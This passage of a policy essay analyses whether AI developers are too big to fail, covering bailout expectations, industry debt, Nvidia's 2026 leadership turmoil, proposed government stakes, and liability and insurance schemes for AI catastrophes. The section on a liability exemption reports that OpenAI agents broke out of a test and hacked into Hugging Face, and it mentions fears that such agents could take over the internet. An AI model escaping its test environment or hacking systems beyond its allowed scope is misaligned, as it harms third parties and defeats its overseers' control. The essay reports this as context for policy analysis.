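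On 6 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. But he supported a public reserve of computing power and discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. Such guarantees would protect the factories' lenders, not OpenAI's, although OpenAI would gain from a larger supply of chips.

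Critics also seized on a podcast in which Altman had told the economist Tyler Cowen that once something gets "sufficiently huge", the federal government is "kind of the insurer of the last resort". Cowen had been asking about government insurance of the kind that covers nuclear power. In his post of 6 November, Altman said they had been discussing catastrophic harm, such as a huge cyberattack, and not the cost of data centres. His explanation fits the conversation better than PC Gamer's reading, which was that the government would rescue a large enough company, though that reading is understandable because Altman's examples were financial crises and the mistakes of insurance companies. Altman's remark concerns who pays for an accident, which is a separate question from the company debts Friar was discussing.

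The administration refused at once. On 7 November, officials speaking anonymously said they had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also ruled out a bailout. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* recounts Sacks's point that needing AI does not mean needing OpenAI.

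A few weeks later Sacks wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added. The Open Markets Institute treats the post as an early hint of a bailout. Sacks may have wanted growth to continue without wanting to save any particular company, but a lender could reasonably conclude that officials would find it very hard to accept a collapse of the whole sector, whatever they had promised.

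### Investment and debt in 2026

Madhani and Rugaber (2026) report in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* that the largest technology companies have spent roughly $800 billion this year on data centres and equipment. They cite a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that AI investment could total $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, or about 3.6 percent of the US economy. That averages almost $1.3 trillion a year.

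Revenue is growing quickly but from a much lower base. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites an estimate by J.P. Morgan analysts that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify $5 trillion of investment. OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier developer, earned about $17 billion between them in 2025. By March 2026, each reported annualized sales of about $19 billion.

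The industry's total debt is harder to measure, because much of the borrowing does not appear in the accounts of the companies that will have to repay it. In one deal, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital borrowed $27 billion to build a data centre for Meta. Meta's lease payments support the loan, but the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, according to New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*. Other companies have borrowed against their chips, or against rent they expect to collect. Some of the lenders are private credit funds, which raise money from pension funds and other investors and don't face the same rules as banks. Banks also lend to these funds.

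Large technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, and some no longer can. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that in October Meta's spending exceeded the cash it brought in, and its shares plunged. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy. His opinion is relevant because the Treasury Secretary makes the final decision on a systemic-risk certification for a bank.

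### Proposals for government stakes

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, but that Anthropic was not taking part. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for this plan, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). By July OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to US sovereign funds, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

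At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives for OpenAI, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $42 billion and a 50 percent stake about $425 billion. The public would gain if the company did well, but the government would lose money if it failed. That would give the government one more reason to rescue it, and creditors know this. German Landesbanken, for example, kept a weaker, implicit guarantee after 2005 partly because they were still state-owned. A government that owned shares in one developer might also regulate it more gently or favour it over competitors.

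When the government takes a stake during a rescue, as the FDIC did when it took four-fifths of Continental Illinois, it reduces what the existing owners keep. The 2026 proposals would instead give the government shares in healthy companies, which would add to the expectation of rescue without reducing what the owners would keep in one. Critics on the right have a broader objection. Kyrylenko (2026) argues in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that such stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington.

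### The Nvidia turmoil of November 2026

Shares in Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, fell more than 14 percent at the open on 12 November 2026 and then recovered about half of the loss, according to Tangermann (2026), in *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*.

AI shares kept falling over the following days. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Trump's allies told him Huang was "too big to fail", and that Trump phoned into a board meeting on Sunday 22 November to argue for Huang's return. The next day the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. According to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, the board said that it had received input from "senior levels" of the government and was therefore confident he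 posed no national security risk. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent and the S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent.

Some critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). The word "bailout" fits poorly, because the government spent no money and promised nothing to creditors, and Nvidia was in no danger of bankruptcy. *The NVIDIA Bailout* (Siegler, 2026) also uses the word, but describes the company's finances as "exceptional". Much of the rise in the share price probably reflected investors' high opinion of Huang, and they might have been just as pleased if the board had changed its mind on its own.

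The intervention did resemble a rescue in one respect, since a president acted because he feared what falling share prices would do to the economy. The beneficiaries were Nvidia's shareholders and chief executive, and in the theory of Cordella and colleagues, support for owners and managers is the most harmful kind. If investors now expect a president to act whenever AI shares fall far enough, they have less reason to worry about a company's risks, even when it is far from insolvency. A single episode centered on one man's job is weak grounds for that expectation, but investors drew large conclusions from a single congressional hearing in 1984.

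The episode also lacked the safeguards of a certification, such as votes by two boards and notice to Congress. Nvidia's board did not say which officials had advised it or what they knew. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked for their names. Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million in Nvidia investments at the end of 2025, according to Madhani and Rugaber. The White House says outside managers run his portfolio and he cannot influence it. Requiring several officials to agree in writing would at least reduce the influence of any one person's interests.

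An important company may also become harder to police. Federal authorities were still investigating Nvidia's business practices when officials gave the board their assurances. Curi and colleagues report that officials who had criticised the company now risked a backlash from the president. Bessent had called for a "dramatic shakeup" at Nvidia, but he softened his position on the day of Trump's call. His change of mind is also hard to reconcile with his statement in October that the AI boom posed no systemic risk.

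On 1 December Trump said he had averted a "market collapse" by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). As with the bank rescues, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Siegler thinks Nvidia's shares might have brought down the whole market, or might have stabilised once investors absorbed the news.

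### Can Congress rule out a bailout?

In the *Wall Street Journal*, Senator Adam Schiff responded to the turmoil with *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026). He wants Congress to make clear that taxpayers will not rescue the industry or its investors. He puts this year's investment at nearly $1 trillion and warns that billionaire investors may be counting on a bailout like the one in 2008. He also says AI is already 3.6 percent of the economy, but Madhani and Rugaber give that figure for projected investment.

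Schiff's own account of 2008 shows why investors might doubt him. Officials said that the trouble in mortgage lending was contained, and then they "begged Congress" for an industry-wide bailout, which both parties reluctantly approved. He also warns that an AI downturn could destabilise the economy, which is the main reason a later Congress might break the promise. His proposal to reduce the industry's debt before a crisis is more convincing. Chari and Kehoe's work on bailouts implies that a government is less tempted to rescue companies that owe less.

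Opposition to a bailout comes from both parties. Horowitz (2026), writing for a conservative audience in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, fears that Washington is moving back toward the doctrine of 2008. Sanders wants the technology industry's owners to pay for any failures. This opposition makes a refusal somewhat more credible, because a politician who approved a rescue would face critics in both parties. But Congress approved the bank bailouts even though they were also unpopular across the political spectrum.

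*How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) contains a more elaborate charge, against the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill to ease permitting that the Senate passed in November and sent to the House. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer concede that nothing in the bill requires taxpayers to rescue AI companies. They use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief, looser rules or protection from competition. They argue that the bill props up the AI industry by writing the industry's preferred energy policies into law and speeding the construction of data centres. Scherer also wrote the Open Markets Institute's report, so the two works are not independent.

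Block's distinction is useful, but "bailout" is a misleading name for this bill. Easier permits help a company that is doing well at least as much as one that is failing, and they don't repay lenders after a collapse. The bill may be an undeserved subsidy and may encourage too much building, but it gives creditors little reason to stop watching a borrower's risks.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer make a stronger point about debt. In the summer of 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important rules on securitisation (bundling loans and selling shares in them to investors). If the exemption spreads risky AI loans among pension funds and insurers, more people will lose money in a crash, and officials will find it harder to refuse a rescue.

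### Are AI companies like banks?

Scherer argues in a report for the Open Markets Institute that technology companies are not like banks and that their collapse would not spread in the same way. The basic difference is that a developer has no depositors who can rush to withdraw their money. Its shareholders can sell their shares but can't demand their money back from the company, and most lenders have to wait until a loan falls due.

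Sacks and Altman both stressed that competitors could take over from a failed company. Leicht adds that much of the money in the AI boom consists of commitments to data centres and chips that do not yet exist, and that others could use the data centres already built. A car factory is much harder to repurpose. He also doubts that politicians would want to rescue OpenAI. The car makers rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in politically important states, and the government rescued Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI has few employees, and AI is unpopular. A crash would also weaken the claim that the country can't do without the technology, since it would suggest that customers were not willing to pay enough for it.

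That last point is less persuasive than when Leicht made it. An AI company can now fail because it borrowed too much or lost customers to a rival, even though its technology is plainly valuable, just as many railways went bankrupt while people still needed the trains.

The opposing case depends mostly on debt. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, set it out in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. If OpenAI faltered, other companies would feel less pressure to buy chips. Nvidia's chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so a fall in demand would reduce what lenders could recover.

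Suppose several data-centre companies have each borrowed 70 against chips worth 100. If one company fails alone and its chips sell for 90, its lender gets all its money back. But if demand for chips collapses and the price falls to 50, that lender loses 20, and the surviving companies' chips are also worth less than their loans. When a survivor's loan falls due, a lender that still advances 70 percent of the chips' value will offer only 35, and the company must find the other 35 elsewhere or default. If it defaults, its chips go on sale too and push the price down further. This would probably take months, whereas a bank run can cause a collapse in days, but it could still bring down companies that had paid every bill on time.

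The companies are also tied together by ownership and trade. Chip makers and cloud companies invest in developers, which use the money to buy chips and computing time from them. The Vanderbilt paper by Ramzanali warns that these ties could quickly spread a small problem at one company to the rest. Dayen (2026), in *The Bank of Nvidia*, likens Nvidia to a bank because it takes in its customers' money when they buy chips and then lends against those chips. The comparison is loose, because a customer that has bought a chip can't withdraw its money in a panic. But if its customers failed, Nvidia would suffer as both their supplier and their financier.

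These links weaken the argument that rivals would take over. That argument works well if one developer fails through its own mistakes. But if OpenAI's failure also brought down the companies that might replace it, or if a general loss of confidence hit all of them, there might be few buyers left. Acharya and Yorulmazer described the same problem for banks. It would give AI companies, like banks, a reason to make the same bets as their rivals.

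Leicht suspects that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail, whether or not a rescue comes. Its deals with other companies and foreign governments create partners who would lobby for its survival. YRC gained from a loosely defined claim to be important, and an AI developer has a similar reason to make itself hard to replace. But large computing deals also have an ordinary commercial purpose, so signing many of them is poor evidence that a company is seeking a rescue.

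Even a severe crash might not justify rescuing AI companies. Ramzanali distinguishes a burst bubble that mostly harms the technology industry, as in 2000, from a crash that spreads through the economy, as in 2008. He cites an estimate that an AI bust on the scale of the dot-com one could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Most of that loss would come from falling share prices, and repaying an AI company's lenders would do little to reverse it. Helping banks or insurers that had lent too much, or workers who lost their jobs, would address the damage more directly. Singh takes the danger seriously but does not expect the government to provide a backstop.

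### Keeping the data centres running

Customers' dependence and national security are reasons to keep an AI company's models and data centres working, though they are often offered as reasons to save the company itself. New Consensus points out that banks use AI to detect fraud and decide on loans, so a sudden loss of service could disrupt them. A government agency that relied on one developer's models would have the same problem. Neither the banks nor the agency would need the developer to keep the same shareholders or repay its creditors in full.

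Suppose a failed developer owes 100 and a buyer will pay 60 for its models, data centres and contracts. If a court approves the sale, the service continues, creditors receive 60 and shareholders receive nothing. If the government adds 40 so that creditors lose nothing, customers get the same service, but the extra 40 would encourage lenders to be careless next time. The FDIC similarly separates keeping services running from repaying creditors in full when it moves a failed bank's business into a bridge bank, and American bankruptcy law already allows many companies to keep operating while they reorganise or look for a buyer.

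A developer would need cash to run its data centres in the meantime. The government could lend it the money and insist on being repaid before earlier creditors. Officials did not insist on that priority for most of YRC's assets. Customers would keep their service, but the earlier creditors would still bear their losses.

Such a sale could go wrong in several ways. A new owner will keep a model running only if customers pay more than it costs to run. That might be true even if the developer had heavy losses, since the new owner could stop spending on the next model. If the buyer were a large competitor, the industry would become more concentrated, as banking did after the sale of First Republic. A hurried sale could also give a foreign rival control of valuable models. And much of a developer's value lies in its staff, who can leave. Trump justified his intervention at Nvidia by pointing to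 the "vast amount of knowledge" in Huang's brain and the danger that a Chinese company might hire him. If a company's value did depend on one person, neither a sale nor a payment to its creditors could preserve it.

### Proposals for handling a failed company

The Open Markets Institute wants politicians to rule out a bailout in advance and deal with the consequences of a crash through other policies. Its report offers rebuttals to the arguments companies are likely to make, including strategic importance and the danger of contagion. That could help, because officials have to decide quickly and often hear mainly from people who would gain from a rescue. But better arguments won't remove the temptation to bail companies out if a collapse does threaten the economy.

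Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, also opposes bailing out AI companies and their financiers. He wants Congress to prepare laws before a crash, because lawmakers tend to shelve slower reforms once one begins. Congress would restrict opaque debt and the circular investments between AI companies and their suppliers. The government would turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and continue AI research that companies stopped funding. Another proposal would separate companies that develop AI models from those that own data centres, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. If that worked, a developer could fail without the data centres failing too. The separation could also make developers depend more on a few outside suppliers.

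New Consensus, a policy group, proposes to convert failed companies into public utilities. Officials would designate certain firms as "Systemically Important Technology Institutions", and an AI provider on the list would become a public research utility if it failed. The government would pay only for physical infrastructure and proven intellectual property, using levies on the industry. Shareholders could expect to lose nearly everything if their company failed, so the plan would not encourage them to gamble.

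The effect on creditors depends on the price the government pays. In the example above, paying 60 would leave them no better off than an ordinary sale. If the government paid 80 because officials valued the data centres at what they had cost to build, creditors would gain 20, and expecting this, they would charge less for risk when they lent. The levy could also fall due just when the surviving companies were short of money. And investors could take an official list as a sign of which firms the state would protect, as they did when important banks were named.

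Nationalisation would go further. Sanders's plan for the public to own half of a company would apply while the company was still healthy, so it would give the government influence over the risks the company took. Supporters could argue that this is better than waiting to buy the company after it fails. But the government would have to pay for the shares or find a legal way to take them, and as a half owner it would find it very hard to let the company's creditors lose money.

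| Proposal | Who keeps the service running | What existing creditors could expect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a bailout in advance | A private buyer, if one appears | Losses, if they believe the refusal | Officials may change their minds in a crisis |
| Prepare reforms for a crash (Ramzanali) | Private buyers and a public cloud | What the assets fetch | Congress must act before the crisis or very soon after it |
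| Convert failed firms into utilities (New Consensus) | A public utility | A price that officials set | Officials may pay too much |
| Take half of each company (Sanders) | The company itself | Probably a rescue | The state would share the owners' losses |

The proposals are partly compatible. Limits on debt would make it easier for a government to keep refusing a rescue, and a ready plan for running the data centres would let officials protect customers while creditors took their losses. Selling to a private buyer at auction, with a public utility as a fallback, would also avoid much of the problem of setting a price. Without these preparations, a government would have a much stronger reason to save the whole company.

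### Do lenders already expect a rescue?

Leicht argues that the prospect of a bailout must reassure anyone thinking of funding OpenAI, and Schiff suspects that investors are counting on one. Neither offers evidence from prices. Their reasoning is plausible, but AI companies can raise money cheaply for other reasons, mainly that lenders expect AI to be profitable or that a rich company such as Meta has promised to pay the rent.

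The best test would be the one that Berndt and colleagues applied to banks, which compares what lenders charge with the borrower's risk of insolvency. The smaller companies that build and rent out data centres would be the most useful to study, because they carry the most debt relative to their size. An expected rescue of creditors matters less to a developer that raises most of its money by selling shares. The test would be difficult because the terms of private loans are often secret.

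Researchers could also run an event study using two dates. If lenders had been counting on a backstop, AI companies' borrowing costs should have risen relative to those of similar companies outside the industry when the administration ruled one out in November 2025, and fallen after Trump's intervention at Nvidia a year later. The second date is much harder to interpret because Huang's return was good news for Nvidia's business partners whether or not it made a future rescue more likely.

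The limited evidence suggests that lenders did not firmly expect a rescue. Horowitz describes credit markets linked to AI as "flashing warnings" in late November 2026, a week after the president had stepped in. Lenders who were sure that the government would repay them would have had little to worry about. They may still think a rescue is possible and charge somewhat less as a result, but that discount would not necessarily change how a company behaves.

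## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe

Sam Altman said he had a catastrophic accident in mind when he called the government the insurer of last resort. Such an accident would hurt different people from a developer's bankruptcy. Lenders choose to deal with a developer, so they can impose market discipline in advance. The victims of a huge cyberattack or an engineered disease would have made no such choice and could only sue afterwards, for losses that may be far larger than the company's assets.

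### The dispute over a liability exemption

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. One of his reasons was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the damage was minimal but fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

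Amodei wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026).

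Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged a House committee not to give developers "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He testified that the best way to guarantee safety is to make the creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He again opposed an exemption on CNBC on 21 September and said of the developers, "They can slow down any time they want to." According to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (2026), he also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

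Amodei's waiver is different from Bessent's exemption. An antitrust waiver would protect companies from accusations of collusion, but someone harmed by an AI system could still sue its developer. Neither FedScoop nor Wright quotes a developer asking in September for protection from such lawsuits.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the waiver, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, saw it as a call for "a cartel of billionaire AI companies". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think a waiver was necessary and had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He addressed antitrust law but not Bessent's charge about liability.

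Bessent had better grounds for that charge in Illinois, where a bill introduced in February did contain a liability exemption. OpenAI supported the bill in April because it focused on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems", according to Quartz (2026). But Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). On 22 May the state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

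The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers "critical harms", which are disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The disaster must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on its tests. A negligent developer that met the protocol and reporting conditions could therefore owe nothing.

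The developer would write its own protocol. The bill lists the subjects a protocol must cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but doesn't set a minimum safety standard. The publishing requirements would also not apply if the developer did not reasonably foresee that a model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

The $1 billion threshold could leave a developer better off if its model does more damage. Suppose a negligent developer has met the bill's conditions. If its model did $900 million of property damage, the developer could owe all of it, but if the model did $1.1 billion, the developer could owe nothing. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million could therefore cost the developer $900 million.

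### When a developer cannot pay

Even without an exemption, liability is an imperfect guarantee of safety, because a company can't pay more than it has. A firm is judgment-proof to the extent that its assets fall short of the harm it could cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this first among the reasons firms may take too little care. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could benefit from his case for compulsory insurance, though he states that the company did not fund the article. The idea of the judgment-proof firm is decades older than his article and doesn't depend on his proposals.

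Suppose a developer has $200 billion in assets and runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by 0.5 percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. The safeguard would be worth only $1 billion to the developer's owners, because the developer can lose only its $200 billion. If the owners expect the state to preserve half the company's assets after a disaster, the safeguard would be worth $0.5 billion to them.

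| Who bears the loss | Most they could lose | Value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1,000 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer that expects no rescue | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer that expects to keep half its assets | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developer exempt from liability | Nothing from lawsuits | Nothing from lawsuits |

Limited assets account for $4 billion of the $4.5 billion gap between society's gain from the safeguard and that of a developer expecting a rescue. The expected rescue accounts for the other $0.5 billion, which halves the developer's already small incentive from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. The developer would refuse a safeguard costing $3 billion whether or not it expected a rescue, but it would buy one costing $0.8 billion only if it expected no rescue.

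Liability gives a developer even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose another safeguard left the risk at 1 percent but cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion, perhaps by making a runaway system easier to shut down. Society would again gain $5 billion, but the developer would gain nothing because either disaster would ruin it.

The problem does not arise for smaller accidents. If the harm were $100 billion, the developer could pay for all of it, and halving a 1 percent risk would be worth $0.5 billion to both the developer and society. Bessent's principle therefore works well for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, if courts can establish who was at fault.

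The assets available to compensate victims are hard to measure. OpenAI's reported valuation of $850 billion largely reflects profits that investors hope it will earn. Much of that value would vanish after a catastrophe, so the owners would lose it without victims being able to collect it. A valuable developer may therefore be more careful than its ability to pay would suggest, while a struggling one has less to lose.

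Developers may also misjudge the risk. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate it. If the developer in the example thought the risk was 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would value halving the risk at only $0.1 billion. Any company can slow down, as Bessent says, but one that does so alone may lose customers to rivals that don't.

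### When a developer expects help

Economists first used the term "charity hazard" for people who neglect to insure against natural disasters because they expect relief. Trout applies it to firms when the prospect of a bailout or subsidy limits their possible losses. This prospect can make an AI developer less careful only if the developer thinks help is likely and the help would reduce its own losses. Money paid only to victims does not necessarily reduce the developer's losses.

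The government might help a developer without bailing it out, most obviously by containing the disaster, since no government would let a cyberattack spread to punish the company responsible. In the example, if officials reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $400 billion, the developer would still be ruined, so its incentives would not change. But if they reduced the harm from $300 billion to $100 billion, the developer would keep $100 billion that it would otherwise have lost, which would weaken its incentive to prevent the disaster. The government could restore some of that incentive by charging the developer for the emergency work. Giving the developer immunity for whatever it did under official orders would weaken the incentive further.

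Government relief for victims reduces what the developer owes only if victims must give up their claims in exchange or courts subtract the relief from the damages. A government can compensate victims generously without encouraging developers to be careless if it then seeks to recover the money from the developer.

Help through government contracts may be harder to notice. An agency that depends on a developer's models may keep buying them after a disaster, which preserves some of the company's value for its owners. YRC similarly received its loan while the government was suing it.

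Developers that expect the government to shut down models or impose much stricter rules after a catastrophe also have more reason to be careful. But these measures might hurt rivals as well as the developer at fault. If new restrictions cost each of five developers $50 billion, the one at fault would bear only a fifth of the $250 billion in losses it caused the industry. Trout accordingly treats the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's reputation as a collective action problem.

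The case for charity hazard among AI developers is theoretical, because none has yet caused a disaster large enough to test it. It is fairly strong when it comes to relief for victims. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments can't credibly promise to refuse victims relief or to let a critical industry collapse. Bessent's refusal to take responsibility may be sincere, but it faces the same problem as a promise never to rescue a bank. It would be more believable if the law set in advance how much of the cost a developer must bear.

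### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the full risk of a nuclear accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability and arranged for compensation in advance.

Compensation for a nuclear accident now comes in two layers. Each operator must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million for a site with large reactors. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each large reactor it owns, wherever the accident happened. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. A disaster costing $1 trillion would leave more than 98 percent of the losses uncovered.

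The Illinois bill would also have limited liability, but it did not create a fund for victims or require developers to carry insurance.

In 1966 Congress created an official finding for nuclear accidents that resembles a systemic-risk certification but works against the company. If regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up important legal defences, including the defence that it was not at fault. To declare one, regulators must find that a substantial amount of radiation escaped the site and that people or property outside it suffered substantial damage.

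The most serious accident at an American commercial reactor was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about a year to decide that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because too little radiation had escaped. Insurers still paid claims, but the operator kept its legal defences. The decision was reasonable under the criteria, but it means that an operator can come close to a catastrophe without triggering the harsher liability rules.

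Trout's version for AI would avoid that gap. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, he proposes making developers liable regardless of fault for "Critical AI Occurrences", which would include events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap. This would give developers a reason to take near misses seriously, but officials or courts would have to judge how close an event came to disaster, presumably under heavy lobbying.

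It is hard to tell whether the nuclear liability cap made operators less careful. Trout calls the regime a "successful precedent" but doesn't compare operators that had a cap with operators that had none. That comparison would be nearly impossible within the United States, because the cap has covered the industry almost from its beginning. Government inspectors also enforce safety rules, so a good safety record could be due to their work.

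The Act itself gives the operator at fault fairly weak financial incentives. Once the first layer runs out, that operator contributes no more per reactor than operators that had no accident. Its main financial reason to be careful is that an accident can destroy an expensive reactor and the income from it. Some AI accidents would cost a developer less, since a model would still work after helping a terrorist.

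The nuclear industry offers better evidence that companies can police each other. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on third-party liability cover, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. A separate insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants and spreads good practice. After one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout reports that commentators have found the institute very effective, partly because every operator suffers when the public loses trust in one of them.

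### A government fee based on risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure AI developers against harms too large for private insurers to cover. Companies that train models above a certain size would have to participate and pay a fee for each training run.

If the fee equaled the expected harm, it would be 1 percent of $1 trillion in the example, or $10 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $5 billion, the same amount society would gain, so the developer's limited assets would no longer weaken its incentive to reduce risk. The developer would also pay before anything went wrong, unlike a failed bank under the systemic risk exception.

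The fee has to depend on how careful the developer is, and the government has a poor record of setting fees this way. In the nuclear programme, officials set the fee for government cover by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout points out that an operator could lower the fee only by designing a less powerful plant. A fee based on the amount of computing used to train a model would have the same flaw, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

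His solution is to survey experts about the risks, including the developers themselves, and to reward honest answers through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and also predicts how others will answer. The method then scores an answer by how much more common it is than people predicted:

score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

When 20 percent of experts put the risk at 1 in 100, that answer gets a positive score if respondents predicted that 10 percent would, and a negative score if they predicted 40 percent. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign that others hold it too, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. If they also think most other people are answering honestly, they can expect their own honest answer to score best.

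A developer would still want to understate its own risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent experts. But a developer could then gain by exaggerating its competitors' risks, which would raise their fees. The plan would fine companies for colluding and reward whistleblowers, though neither measure would stop a company from exaggerating on its own.

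A harder problem is that experts can answer honestly and still be wrong. The scoring method rewards them for revealing what they believe, and their beliefs about an unprecedented disaster may be little better than guesses. The paper's sample survey question is also about the danger from a model trained with a given amount of computing, so it would produce a fee for models of that size, much like the nuclear fee. For the fee to reflect each developer's safeguards, the survey would need separate questions about them, and outside experts often know little about those safeguards.

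The plan would spend the fees on safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions to it. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, of which $12 million would be public money. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the project would receive no public money. The formula favours research that several developers find useful. This aim is sensible because each developer would otherwise prefer to let the others pay. But there are only a handful of developers, so they could easily arrange to support one another's projects.

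No government could compensate anyone after human extinction, as Trout acknowledges, so for that risk the fee would amount to a tax on danger. The tax could help only to the extent that it rewards developers for reducing the danger.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout's 2025 article discusses private insurance. Insurance normally creates moral hazard, but an insurer has its own money at stake and can inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse cover. If these measures reduce risk by more than the cover increases it, insurance makes the company safer overall.

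He favours a law that would lead a few large developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by the companies it covers. The insurer would cover catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and leave routine claims to the market. A developer could not satisfy the law by setting up its own insurer, because the developer's owners would still carry the risk.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example must carry $400 billion of cover. A fair premium is $4 billion at a 1 percent risk and $2 billion at 0.5 percent. The effect of this insurance depends on whether the insurer can tell these two risks apart, and on whether the law caps the developer's liability at the insured amount. Without a cap, the developer would also lose its own $200 billion in a catastrophe, because the harm is larger than the cover and its assets combined.

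| Arrangement | Saving on the premium | Fall in the developer's own expected loss | Total reward for halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Capped liability, premium reflects risk | $2 billion | None | $2 billion |
| Capped liability, flat premium | None | None | None |
| No cap, premium reflects risk | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| No cap, flat premium | None | $1 billion | $1 billion |

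With a cap, insurance improves on liability alone only if greater safety lowers the developer's premium by more than half as much as it should. If the premium is flat, the cap leaves the developer no financial reason to prevent the disaster except damage to its business. Without a cap, insurance can't make matters worse for a disaster of this size.

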